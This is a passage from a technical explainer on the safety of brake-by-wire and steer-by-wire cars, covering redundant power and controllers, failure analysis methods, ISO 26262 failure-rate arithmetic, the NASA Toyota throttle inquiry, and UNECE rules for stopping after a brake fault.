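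| Left front motor stops | The rotor doesn't move as commanded | Three brakes, about 6.2 m/s² |
| Supply A short-circuits | Its voltage collapses | Two diagonal brakes, about 4.5 m/s² |

Switching to the backup controller takes time. If the controllers send a message every 10 milliseconds and the wheel units wait for three missing messages, a car at 100 km/h travels 0.8 m before the backup takes control. The wheel units should all follow the same controller, because two controllers with slightly different commands could brake the left and right sides unevenly.

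One faulty unit that transmits constantly can block every other message on a network, even if the wires are intact. The second network therefore needs separate wires, and no single faulty unit should be able to block both networks.

The failure of supply A does the most damage because it disables the main controller as well as two brakes. Some designers keep the backup controller simple by leaving out anti-lock braking and stability control. A car built that way would lose anti-lock braking when its two remaining braked wheels have to brake hardest. Powering the main controller from both supplies lets it keep preventing those wheels from locking, but this requires extra circuitry and brings the two supplies close together at one point.

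Effects like this are easy to miss on a diagram. Even a simplified computer model of a similar layout has 59 possible single faults and 1,654 pairs of faults, and the software recalculates 32 system states for each one.

### Electricity as the shared resource

An EMB needs little energy because its motors only have to squeeze the pads against the discs, where friction turns the car's motion into heat. If each of four calipers draws 100 watts on average, the 60 seconds of backup braking required in the earlier example take 24 kilojoules, or 6.7 watt-hours. That is less than 1% of what a typical 12-volt car battery stores.

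Supplying enough power at once is harder. Suppose the four motors draw 2 kW together as they start, and the electronics need at least 10 volts. If a battery has a voltage E without load and an internal resistance R, the most power it can deliver without dropping below a voltage V is

P = V(E − V) / R.

With E = 12.5 volts and a resistance of 5 milliohms, the battery can supply 5 kW. Age and cold raise the resistance. At 15 milliohms, the same battery can supply only 1.7 kW.

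The car therefore has to estimate both the battery's stored energy and its available power. It can track the stored energy by counting the current that flows in and out, and correct the count with the resting voltage. To find the available power, it can apply a brief load and measure how far the voltage drops. A 50-amp pulse lowers the voltage by 0.25 volts if the battery's internal resistance is 5 milliohms, and by 0.75 volts if it is 15. The car should run this test before it moves off and allow for the coldest conditions expected on the trip.

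Power is easier to deliver at a higher voltage. Two front calipers that each draw 1.5 kW together need 250 amps at 12 volts but only 63 at 48 volts, so the same cable loses one-sixteenth as much power as heat.

The 2025 SUV design runs its front brakes at 48 volts. A converter supplies them from the 400-volt traction battery, and a separate 48-volt battery takes over if the converter or the traction battery fails. If the 48-volt battery fails, the converter powers the brakes alone. A two-way converter links the 48-volt side to the 12-volt system that feeds the rear brakes and controllers, so either side can support the other. In simulation, the main converter restored its output in less than 10 milliseconds after a sudden increase in load, and its peak efficiency was above 98%. However, the engineers used a static load, and a brake motor draws current less evenly.

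Links between supplies can also spread a fault. A short circuit on one side pulls the voltage towards zero until it is disconnected, and any closed link pulls down the other side too. An electronic switch in the link has to open before the controllers on the healthy side shut down. If a controller draws 2 amps and has a 2-millifarad capacitor to keep it running while the voltage falls from 12 to 8 volts, the switch has 4 milliseconds to open. A switch stuck closed is a latent fault, so the car should regularly check that it opens. If the switch could not isolate the two sides, two batteries would not be the independent reserves that UNECE requires.

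Feeding every wheel from both power supplies would avoid losing two brakes at once when one supply fails. Schrade calculates that this makes power at a single wheel about ten times more dependable. The component that selects between the supplies limits the improvement, and he expects it to fail about six times in 100 million hours. He finds that two separate supplies, each powering two wheels, are enough for functional safety alone, and puts the probability of losing both at less than one in a trillion per hour. That figure assumes the two supplies fail independently.

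### Surviving a second fault

After a first fault, a car with electromechanical brakes may still brake well but have no backup left. Manufacturers then restrict how it may be driven, because a second fault could remove much of the remaining braking. *Brake-by-Wire System Redundancy Concept for the Double Point of Failure Scenario* (Schlimme and Henze, 2023) proposes a separate layer of braking that would allow the car to be driven with fewer restrictions. This layer consists of a central electric motor and modified parking-brake actuators on the front axle.

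Road tests compared braking with the motor alone, the parking brake actuators alone, and both together, each with its own controls for deceleration and wheel slip. The combination produced high deceleration and worked reliably on slippery roads, plausibly because the motor can change its torque quickly and the actuators can clamp each wheel separately. The front axle also suits a backup because it can do more of the braking than the rear.

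The extra layer is useful only if it still works after the first two faults, so it needs its own control path and access to power. If the central motor brakes by charging the traction battery, a full or cold battery will weaken its braking. The proposal makes a second fault less serious, but it can't compensate for a loss of all electrical power.

### What is in production

The best-documented production car with four EMBs in late 2026 is the Livis version of Li Auto's L9, a large Chinese SUV. Li Auto announced it in February with a full EMB system and called it the first production vehicle to meet China's new braking standard (Global China EV, *Li Auto unveils $80,000 L9 Livis SUV*, 2026). The standard took effect on 1 January. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the car has also completed its filing with China's industry ministry.

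Li Auto's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) says that deliveries of the new L9 began in May. It describes the L9 Livis as having a "fully drive‑by‑wire chassis" but doesn't specify the brake type. Gasgoo's *Li Auto's L9 Livis Core Component Supplier Overview* lists the EMB as standard equipment. The Livis received more than 10,000 orders within two weeks of its launch, according to Li Auto's *May 2026 Delivery Update* (2026). These cars have been on the road for only months, which is too little time to show how the brakes age.

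The evidence for other cars is weaker:

- Chery confirmed EMBs for its Exeed EX7, which Tarantas News' *Chery introduces EMB brake-by-wire technology in Exeed EX7* expected in the first quarter of 2026. Torque News' *I Traced Brembo Sensify's Launch* gives the launch date as 19 April.
- Dongfeng finished winter validation of its first production EMB in March. Gasgoo's *Dongfeng Motor Completes Winter Validation for First EMB Mass-Production Project* describes a third level of protection in case both controllers fail.
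- Brembo's Sensify was on its way to production in May, as Hurd, in *The First Modern Car Without Hydraulic Brakes Is Headed to Production*, reports, but Torque News found no confirmed launch customer.

### Removing the link or keeping it

Suppliers argue that dry brakes respond faster, save energy and simplify the car. In S&P Global's *ZF develops electric brake-by-wire system for future software-defined vehicles*, ZF claims that automatic emergency stops from 100 km/h can be up to 9 m shorter than with conventional brakes. A car covers 9 m in 0.32 seconds at that speed, so the claim is plausible only in comparison with a slow hydraulic system. Compared with a one-unit electrohydraulic brake that responds in 150 milliseconds, even a brake that responded instantly would shorten the stop by at most about 4 m.

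ZF also claims up to 17% more range through better energy recovery. But the drive motor recovers the energy, and an electrohydraulic brake with a disconnected pedal can also leave most gentle braking to that motor. The saving specific to dry brakes comes from pulling the pads clear of the discs. If rubbing pads create 2 newton-metres of drag at each of four wheels with a radius of 0.33 m, the total drag force is 24 N, about 5% of the 500 N an electric car might need at a steady motorway speed. Removing that drag is worthwhile, but the saving is far below 17%.

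Removing the master cylinder, brake pipes and fluid frees space and simplifies assembly and maintenance. However, the car then needs a second power supply, more wiring, and motors and electronics at the wheels, where they are exposed to heat, water and vibration.

The argument for keeping the link is that a rod and hydraulic fluid still work when the software is faulty and every battery is dead. An EMB car has no service brake without electricity.

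After a single electrical fault, however, electromechanical brakes (EMB) can work better than unassisted hydraulic brakes. An EMB car that loses one of its two power supplies can still decelerate at about 4.5 m/s² on a dry road, and the pedal feels normal. Unassisted hydraulic brakes depend on the driver pressing hard enough, which many drivers in Jamson and Smith's tests did not do.

The choice therefore depends on who is in the car. The hydraulic link lets a driver brake after a total electrical failure, including one caused by an error the designers did not foresee. In an empty car, nobody can use the link, so both designs depend on duplicated electronics and power. A hybrid with hydraulic front brakes and electric rear brakes is a reasonable compromise for a car with a driver, because it keeps the pedal connected to the front wheels, which can brake hardest.

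## Analysing how drive-by-wire systems fail

Every electric design in the previous section relies on duplicated parts, so its safety depends on whether anything can disable both copies. This is rarely obvious from a circuit diagram, so engineers combine methods with different starting points. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from single parts, a fault tree starts from the accident, and a systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that controllers give.

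A simplified version of the car with four electromechanical brakes (EMBs) is enough to compare them. It has two channels, each with its own battery, pedal sensors and controller. Channel A works the left front and right rear brakes, and channel B works the other two. Either channel alone can slow the car at about 4.5 m/s². An electronic switch links the two power supplies so that one can support the other, and it should open if either side short-circuits.

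### Starting from the parts

In an FMEA, engineers list every part or function and every way it can fail, then trace each failure to its effect on the car. They also record the likely causes. Once they have a design to examine, they rate how often each cause will occur and how likely the car is to detect it. A few rows for the illustrative brake might read:

| Part | How it fails | Effect on the car | How the car can detect it |
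|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensor in channel A | Reading sticks | Channel B brakes alone | The sensor disagrees with its partner |
| Controller A | Stops sending commands | Channel B brakes alone | Messages stop arriving |
| Left front motor | Jams with the pads clamped | Brakes unasked and pulls to the left | The rotor doesn't move as commanded |
| Link switch | Sticks open | None, until one battery weakens | A test that closes it |
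| Link switch | Sticks closed | None, until one supply short-circuits | A test that opens it |

It is worth going through every part because an engineer who thinks only about losing the brakes could easily overlook a fault like the jammed motor, where a brake comes on by itself. The two link-switch rows describe latent faults, so each needs a test.

The detection column needs checking for a driverless car, because some entries may depend on a driver noticing the fault, as Mohan and colleagues found with Scania's fault checks.

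The main weakness of an FMEA is that engineers normally consider one failure at a time. A short circuit in supply A disables one channel, which is tolerable, and a link switch that sticks closed has no effect by itself. Neither fault looks alarming in the table, but together they pull down both supplies and leave the car without brakes.

### Working back from a car that cannot stop

Engineers find such combinations with a fault tree. They write the accident at the top, here "car cannot stop", and work down through its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. In the illustrative brake, the accident happens only when channel A AND channel B are lost. Each channel is lost if its supply OR its pedal sensors OR its controller fails, so nine pairs of failures can stop the car from braking.

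The branch for the supplies contains a tenth pair, the short circuit with the stuck link switch. This pair disables both channels even though nothing in channel B has failed. A minimal cut set is a set of failures just large enough to cause the top event, and engineers worry most about the smallest ones. For example, if both controllers are earthed through the same bolt, the bolt appears under both sides of the AND gate and its failure alone is a minimal cut set. An FMEA can miss this if two suppliers each list "loss of earth" on their own worksheet and nobody notices that they mean the same bolt.

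Engineers can also use a fault tree to calculate how likely a failure is. For rare events, they add the probabilities under an OR gate and multiply those under an AND gate, provided the events are independent. If one supply or the other short-circuits once in 10 million hours, and the link switch is stuck closed 0.1% of the time, the two faults together disable the brakes about once in 10 billion hours.

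However, the fault tree shows only the causes of the event at its top. The jammed left front motor doesn't appear in this one because the car can still stop. Unrequested braking needs a second tree, which analysts will draw only if they think of that failure.

### Unsafe commands from working parts

The third method, STPA, can find hazards that arise even when nothing breaks. Engineers first name the loss they want to prevent, such as a crash, and draw the system as a set of control loops, with controllers, actuators, sensors and the signals between them. For each command, they then look for situations in which it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, or to give it too early, too late, too strongly or for too long. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might omit or give the command in one of these dangerous ways.

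Becker and colleagues give an example from anti-lock braking. The controller correctly lowers the brake pressure at a slipping wheel, but keeps lowering it after the wheel has regained its grip. The software may be repeating its last command until a new wheel-speed reading arrives, or the speed message may have a low priority on the network and be waiting behind other traffic. The wheel can lose its braking in this way even if the sensor, network and controller each meet their specifications.

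In the example brake, both controllers could read the same late messages and run the same software. They would then release their wheels at the same time, so the second channel would not help.

| Weakness | FMEA | Fault tree for "car cannot stop" | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left front brake jams on | Found | Outside the tree | Found as braking without a request |
| Short circuit with link switch stuck closed | Two harmless-looking rows | Found | Easy to miss, because it starts from commands |
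| Late speed message releases the brakes | Easy to miss, because no part fails | Missed unless someone already suspects it | Found |

A skilled analyst could find all three with any of the methods, so the table shows only which of them each method makes easy to find. STPA produces long lists of problems without probabilities, so engineers need another way to decide which to tackle first.

### The US study of a hydraulic brake

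The study by Becker and colleagues shows that these methods produce a lot of material even for an ordinary hydraulic brake. They identified hazards using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the guide-word method described earlier, and the first part of STPA. They then looked for causes using a functional FMEA and the second part of STPA.

| Method | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
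| Functional FMEA | 15 brake subsystems and components, 5 connected systems | 86 failure modes, 195 potential faults |
| STPA, first part | 15 commands by the controller or driver | 159 unsafe control actions |
| STPA, second part | Every component and connection | 722 causal factors |

HAZOP produced nine vehicle-level hazards and STPA produced 13. Only HAZOP identified the hazard of a car rolling the wrong way if the electronics fail while holding it on a hill. STPA listed separate hazards for cases where a controller resolves conflicting commands badly, such as when the driver and an automatic system want different amounts of braking. The analysts merged these into broader hazards, so the two methods differed less in what they found than the difference in counts implies.

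Half of the 722 causal factors are external disturbances or harmful interactions with other equipment in the car, while only 51 are software errors. These counts don't measure how dangerous each type is, because the analysts applied the same 26 guide words to every component and connection. One kind of disturbance can therefore appear many times, whereas a single software entry can cover any number of mistakes.

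Of the 198 requirements that resulted, 91 concern the control module and 27 the sensors that measure the car's motion. Several deal directly with redundancy:

- The system must test critical sensors, memory and communications at start-up, periodically or continuously.
- It must not issue electronic braking commands until it has checked the communication channels at start-up.
- If designers duplicate a part, they must verify that a power or communication failure in one copy cannot affect the other.
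- If both copies fail, the system must disable all its electronic functions and light a red lamp.

The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the study's example of a warning strategy, which uses an amber lamp for the same state. Many limits are also still "to be determined", including the time allowed to reach a safe state, because the analysis concerned a generic system.

The analysis did not cover brake-by-wire, regenerative braking or faults inside other vehicle systems. The analysts drew no fault tree and did not consider redundant sensors until they wrote the requirements. They recommend repeating the work once a manufacturer has chosen its safety measures, and for an EMB car this is essential. Only seven of the 198 requirements concern the power supply, which is reasonable if the driver can still brake without power but far too few if nobody can.

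### The arithmetic of two channels

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint. These failures should violate an ASIL D safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour), and an ASIL C goal less than once in 10 million hours. Two further targets apply to safety-related parts. At ASIL D, at least 99% of these parts' combined failure rate must come from faults that are harmless on their own or covered by a safety mechanism, and at least 90% of that portion must come from faults that do not stay latent.

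Suppose that each channel of the illustrative brake fails once in a million hours, so that its failure rate λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹².

This figure is ten thousand times better than the target, which is why duplication looks so attractive, but it leaves out two things.

The first is common-cause failure. Engineers often describe it with a factor β, the share of a channel's failures that disable the other channel as well. If β is 2%, both channels fail together at a rate of

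βλ = 0.02 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is twice the target.

The second is the latent fault. Suppose that a failed channel goes unnoticed until a check every 1,000 hours. A fault then stays hidden for 500 hours on average, so at any moment there is a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that a given channel has already failed. The other channel fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, which gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Either channel can be the one that fails first, so the total is twice that, or

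λ²τ = 10⁻¹² × 1,000 = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

where τ is the time between checks.

| How the car loses both channels | Rate per hour | Share of the ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent failures in the same hour | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% |
| A second failure while the first is hidden | 10⁻⁹ | 10% |
| One cause disables both | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 200% |

A fleet of a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, accumulates 400 million driving hours annually. The calculation that assumes independent failures predicts one complete loss of braking across the fleet in about 2,500 years. Including common causes and latent faults raises the prediction to eight a year.

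### What this means for diversity and self-tests

Adding a third identical channel hardly helps, because an event that disables two will often disable all three. Better parts reduce the common-cause rate only in proportion to the drop in each channel's failure rate. Halving the channel failure rate lowers the common-cause rate to 10⁻⁸, which still uses up the whole target. The most effective change is to reduce β, which in this example has to fall below about 0.9% to leave room for latent faults.

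Designers reduce β by making the channels different and keeping them apart, but each measure works only against particular causes. Separate cable routes and housings protect against water, heat and crash damage, but not against software errors. Controllers with different processors and separately written software protect against many design errors, but not against a mistake in the specification both teams used. Schrade examines, among other approaches, letting the drive motor's control unit take over from a failed brake controller. This provides some diversity without adding another control unit, since the two units already have different jobs.

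With diverse channels, the manufacturer has to develop and test two designs, each with its own faults. The two channels may also respond slightly differently, which makes it harder to tell a fault from normal variation.

ISO 26262 gives manufacturers a strong incentive to claim that redundant elements are independent, because it lets them split an ASIL D requirement between two such elements and develop each to a lower grade, such as ASIL B. Mohan and colleagues stress that manufacturers must show the elements are sufficiently independent. Specialists in each subsystem hold much of the evidence, while the architects who decide on the split see only the whole vehicle. If the specialists know about a shared connector and the architects don't, the car may end up with two less rigorously developed channels and no real redundancy.

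Self-tests reduce the latent-fault figure. If the car tests both channels fully at every start and each trip lasts an hour, the rate falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹². If it never tests them during a working life of 5,000 hours, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹, half the target. A test that detects 90% of faults leaves the other 10% hidden for the life of the car and gives a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, however often it runs. Once a car tests itself at every start, detecting a larger share of faults lowers the rate more than testing more often.

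The car also has to detect when the channel in control fails, or the backup will never take over. The share of failures it detects is called diagnostic coverage. Suppose that channel A commands all four brakes and fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and that channel B takes over only after A's failure has been detected. With 99% coverage, the car loses its brakes at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, even though B still works. With 95% coverage, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

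*Design and implementation of a fault-tolerant drive-by-wire system* (Altby and Majdandzic, 2014) examines this effect for a pair of central control units. It uses Markov models, which describe a system as a set of states (both units working, one failed, and so on) with a rate for each change of state. It compares perfect coverage with 99%, 98% and 95%, with a target of 99.999% reliability after ten years. If the car runs for 5,000 hours in that time, the target allows an average of 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fifth of the ASIL D figure.

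### How much the numbers can bear

The result of the calculation depends mainly on β, which is a guess. The illustrative brake meets the target if β is 0.5%, but misses it by a factor of ten if β is 10%. The true value is hard to measure because a common-cause failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour means one failure in 50 million hours. A thousand cars running day and night would take almost six years to have one.

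The failure rates of single parts are better founded, but they also have weaknesses. Engineers take them from reliability handbooks, some dating from the 1990s, or from the warranty records of similar parts, which usually cover only about the first three years of a car's life. The formulas above also use a constant failure rate, although corrosion and wear become more likely with age. A brake could match its predicted failure rate throughout the warranty period and fail much more often at 12 years old.

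The calculation can't account for software errors, because a programming error is present from the day the car leaves the factory and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur. Two controllers running the same program on the same inputs will therefore fail at the same moment. The 10⁻⁸ target applies only to random hardware failures, so a brake with dangerous software can still meet it. ISO 26262 addresses software by requiring a rigorous development process, and nobody can confidently convert that rigour into a failure rate.

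The arithmetic is still useful for comparing designs. For example, it shows that for almost any plausible β, money is better spent on making two channels different than on adding a third identical one. It is much less useful for proving that a particular brake is safe enough.

### Steering has no safe position

Steering is harder to make safe than braking or propulsion. A faulty throttle can close, which slows the car, and a faulty wheel brake can release, as long as the others can stop the car. In a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, no fixed position of the road wheels is safe. The car leaves the road at the next bend if the wheels straighten, or at the end of the current bend if they hold their last angle.

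A steering failure also leaves very little time to respond. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car at 100 km/h that goes straight drifts 0.77 m from its path in one second and 3.1 m in two. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side. Even full braking takes about four seconds to stop the car. Steer-by-wire must therefore keep steering after a fault, at least until the car has stopped.

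Electrical interference or radiation can upset a processor without damaging it, and a restart then clears the fault. Altby and Majdandzic added a hardware monitor that restarts a failed control unit. Because a unit may restart in the middle of a bend, it recovers the current steering value from network messages instead of defaulting to straight ahead. The design has a separate procedure for when both units start at once.

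### Steering with the brakes

Altby and Majdandzic used the brakes as the backup for the steering. If the car brakes only its left wheels, it turns left. This backup needs no extra motors in a car that can already control each brake separately.

A simple model shows what it costs. Suppose that the steering has failed so that the front wheels swivel freely, like castors, and produce no sideways force. The rear tyres then have to supply all of it. If the left and right wheels are a distance w apart and the rear axle is a distance b behind the centre of gravity, braking on one side at a deceleration a produces a sideways acceleration of

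aw / (2b).

When w and b are both 1.6 m, the car gains 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration for every 2 m/s² of one-sided braking. To follow the 500 m bend at 100 km/h, it needs 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so it has to brake at about 3.1 m/s². The wheels on the inside of the bend can provide up to about 3.5 m/s² on a dry road, which is just enough to hold the lane, but not on a wet road with half the grip.

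Steering with the brakes also weakens an emergency stop, because any braking on the outside of the bend cancels some of the turning effect. At first, the car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s², compared with 7.7 m/s² when the steering works. As the car slows, the sideways force needed to take the bend falls with the square of the speed. But the car can turn only while braking, so it cannot reach a distant lay-by this way unless the motor makes up for the lost speed. The results will differ if the steering has jammed instead of going free, or if the suspension makes the front wheels turn when one of them brakes.

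The more serious drawback is a loss of independence. Becker and colleagues rated pulling to one side only B because they assumed working steering. They add that the same hazard may deserve a higher grade in an analysis of the steering, where the analysts can assume working brakes. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but if the brakes back up the steering, a power supply failure that weakens both systems invalidates both assumptions. An engineer should therefore draw one fault tree for "car leaves its lane" that includes both systems and their shared supplies, networks and sensors.

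A diagonal brake split helps here because the car still has a working brake on each side after one supply fails. It can still turn either way, though with roughly half the force.

### The Toyota throttle inquiry

An electronic throttle has an obvious safe state, but its controller must detect a fault before it can enter that state. The best-known investigation of this problem began after American drivers reported unintended acceleration in their Toyotas. NHTSA asked for help from NASA's engineering and safety centre, whose team had access to Toyota's designs, engineers and source code. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focuses on the 2005 Camry.

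The pedal had two sensors, and the controller compared their signals. If one sensor failed, a "limp home" mode limited the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle. If either sensor showed a released pedal, the controller cut the fuel when the engine ran above 2,500 revolutions per minute. NASA identified two ways in which the electronics could in theory defeat these protections without storing a fault code. Two electrical faults in the pedal circuit could together produce signals like those of a pressed pedal, or the main processor could malfunction in a way that the monitoring system did not detect.

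The team found a real example of the first of the two electrical faults. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, the two sensor signals were connected by a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that sometimes grows from tin-plated metal and conducts electricity. If this short circuit appeared while the car was moving, the controller detected it, turned on a warning lamp and entered limp-home mode. But disconnecting the battery then cleared the fault code, and it did not return. When the driver pressed the pedal slowly, the throttle responded jerkily and could open fully. The short circuit was a latent fault in a two-sensor system, and it left the car exposed to a second fault.

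With this fault alone, releasing the pedal still closed the throttle and the brakes worked fully. Unwanted acceleration required a second short circuit with just the right resistance, in the right place and in the right order. NASA found no sign of the necessary faults in six cars bought from owners who had complained, and warranty records did not show the pattern of pedal fault codes it would have expected. Strong electromagnetic interference sometimes made the engine slow or stall, but did not open the throttle in any of the six cars. The team examined more than 280,000 lines of software and found no path to unintended acceleration.

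The inquiry therefore found an electronic cause unlikely for the large throttle openings that owners described, but could not rule one out. NASA wrote that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". No car reproduced the problem by itself, and no car recorded what its software had been doing beforehand. The team could not observe the inside of the controller as it ran, and did not study faults in timing margins.

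Testing could not have settled the matter either. Owners reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles, and Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system testing, one-fortieth of that distance. Even if the electronics had caused every reported event, the tests would probably have shown none. If Toyota's 11 million hours of software testing had also revealed no dangerous faults, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that such faults occur less than once in about 3.7 million hours, which is 27 times the ASIL D rate.

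Public statements were less careful. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as saying "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a lead NASA engineer, who said only that the team had found no evidence of an electronic cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the investigators had reached their conclusions.

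The known causes, sticking pedals and pedals trapped by floor mats, were both mechanical. Complaint data gave little support to the theory of an electronic cause, since complaints did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles but did rise with publicity. However, NASA acknowledged that voluntary complaints are a poor basis for estimating rates.

NASA found no electrical fault in the throttle system that could disable the brakes, but the two systems were linked through engine vacuum. The brake booster relies on this vacuum, and the engine produces little of it when the throttle is wide open, so a driver who pumped the pedal lost some or all of the booster's assistance. This link matters to brake designers because separate analyses of the throttle and the brakes could easily miss it. In an NHTSA demonstration at up to 30 mph, a Camry with no vacuum left in the booster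 and the throttle open to 35 degrees could still slow at 0.25 g, but the driver had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force (about 500 N).

NASA also noted that letting the brake pedal override the throttle protects against unwanted engine power, whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or software. The Camry had this override in limp-home mode, but not when the tin-whisker fault allowed full throttle. After the inquiry, NHTSA considered requiring brake override. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (2018), which NHTSA sponsored, later applied the same kind of guide-word analysis to electronic throttles in fuel-cell hybrids.

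## Driving and stopping after a brake fault

A car that meets legal requirements can still stop after one brake fault, but it must first detect the fault. It must then isolate the failed part, switch to the backup, warn people, slow down, find a place to stop and stay there. A second fault before it stops could leave it with no brakes.

### Finding the fault and switching over

Even while cruising, a car can detect within milliseconds that a controller has stopped communicating or that the supply voltage is collapsing. A seized brake motor is harder to detect because it shows no symptoms until the car next brakes. The car can test for such faults by pressing the pads lightly against the discs every few minutes and checking that the pressure or the motor's position changes as expected.

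During a stop, the controller can compare the braking it requested with the braking it gets. Pressure or clamping force is a better measure for this than deceleration, and it also shows which wheel is weak. Even without a fault, a 5% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and ice can reduce it far more. The designer has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault. Sensor noise will trigger false alarms if the limit is too tight, and each one can make a driverless car stop unnecessarily, perhaps on a motorway, but a limit that is too loose can leave a weak brake unnoticed until an emergency.

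The car should isolate the failed part before the backup takes over. Otherwise, a backup pump could push the remaining fluid out through the leak that disabled the first unit.

The example requirement for a driverless car allowed 0.3 seconds from the fault to effective backup braking. If switching off the failed channel takes 0.1 seconds, as Schrade assumes, 0.2 seconds remain. The stability-control pump in the earlier example took 0.45 seconds to reach full pressure, so it would need about 0.2 seconds to reach roughly half pressure, which is enough to slow the car at 3 m/s². That leaves no time to detect the fault. A designer can gain time by starting the backup pump whenever the car brakes hard, without waiting for a fault, though this adds some noise and wear. The drive motor can also provide some braking while the pressure builds, if the battery can take the charge.

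### Who takes over

The car's next action depends on who is responsible for the driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance that a driver supervises (level 2). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive the car at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads while a driver remains available to take over (level 3). The figures below come from those two texts. The Council of the European Union lists both among the regulations that the World Forum was due to amend in June 2026.

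| After a brake fault | Supervised assistance (Regulation 171) | Driver on call (Regulation 157) | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Warn the driver and withdraw the affected assistance | Ask the driver to take over, or begin to stop at once | Begin the car's own fallback |
| Time for the driver to respond | No fixed figure, but enough to react | At least 10 s, or none after a severe failure | None, as there may be no driver |
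| Who stops the car | The driver | The driver, or the system if the driver does not respond | The system |

Under Regulation 171, the driver is always responsible, so the system may stop assisting after a fault. It must do so gradually where that is safe and show at least a visual warning. UNECE also requires failures to remain controllable, taking the driver's reaction time into account, but does not set a time in seconds. If the fault affects only some functions, the others may keep working.

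This works well when the assistance has failed but the brakes still work. If the booster has failed, the driver loses the system's help and gets a hard pedal at the same moment. Many of Jamson and Smith's drivers braked too weakly in that situation. The system could keep braking through the backup unit until the driver has clearly taken over.

Regulation 171 also requires the car to stop itself if the driver ignores repeated warnings. On a motorway, some systems must be able to change lanes while stopping, towards a slower or emergency lane. But this function is meant for drivers who have fallen ill or asleep, and it needs working brakes.

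Regulation 157 classes a braking system failure as a "severe vehicle failure", along with a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The system ordinarily responds to any significant failure with a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects the failure, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and must shut off any film playing on the car's screens. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and add a physical signal if it has not already given one. A short jab of the brakes can serve as that signal, but it is poorly suited to a brake fault.

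Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver has not responded, the system begins an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately. The manufacturer must declare which failures lead to an immediate stop.

That choice makes a large difference at 130 km/h. The table is for a car with only the legal secondary deceleration of 2.44 m/s² left, and it leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force.

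| Strategy | Distance to standstill | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 267 m | 15 s |
| Slow at 1 m/s² for 10 s, then stop | 451 m | 21 s |
| Hold the speed for 10 s, then stop | 628 m | 25 s |

An immediate stop brings the car to rest soonest, but it may leave the car standing in a motorway lane when the driver could have steered it to the hard shoulder. If the fault is not getting worse, slowing gently while asking the driver to take over is a good compromise.

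Under UNECE rules, the system should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s² during the manoeuvre. This limit matters mainly for the traffic behind. The rules allow harder braking after a severe failure and set no minimum deceleration for the manoeuvre. A car with only secondary braking cannot reach 4.0 m/s², so the limit does not affect it.

After a severe failure, manufacturers may also depart from the usual rules on when the driver's input overrides the system or switches it off. They must declare what they do instead, and the testing body assesses whether it leads to a safe handover. This freedom is valuable after a brake fault, when a driver who looks up from a film and presses an unexpectedly stiff pedal may get less braking than the computer was already providing. The car could avoid this by keeping the computer's braking on until the driver asks for more.

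### When nobody can take over

A driverless car has to make all these decisions alone. A passenger may be unable to brake even if there is a pedal, because a proposed supplement to Regulation 13-H, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the car disable its braking controls while the automated system drives.

The World Forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user, who resumes control on request, from systems that don't. Both kinds must be able to bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for what is usually called a minimal risk condition.

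Some details are unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafting group removed an explanation of how the two kinds of system would differ in reaching that condition because it had not fully explored the differences. The same source records that, in April 2026, SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting requirements. The draft rules required manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the rules did not define. A stop in a fast lane, the case Stolte and colleagues warned about, could therefore go unreported.

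*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the company's October 2020 account of its own approach, describes cars with redundant brake and steering actuators and a second computer that could bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. Waymo also upgraded the redundancy and capacity of the power, network and cooling systems. Remote staff could give the car information but did not drive it.

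The car's response depended on the fault and the surrounding traffic. After a severe and total failure, lower-level computers applied the brakes. After a milder failure, the car drove on to a suitable place, such as a side street, where it could wait for roadside help.

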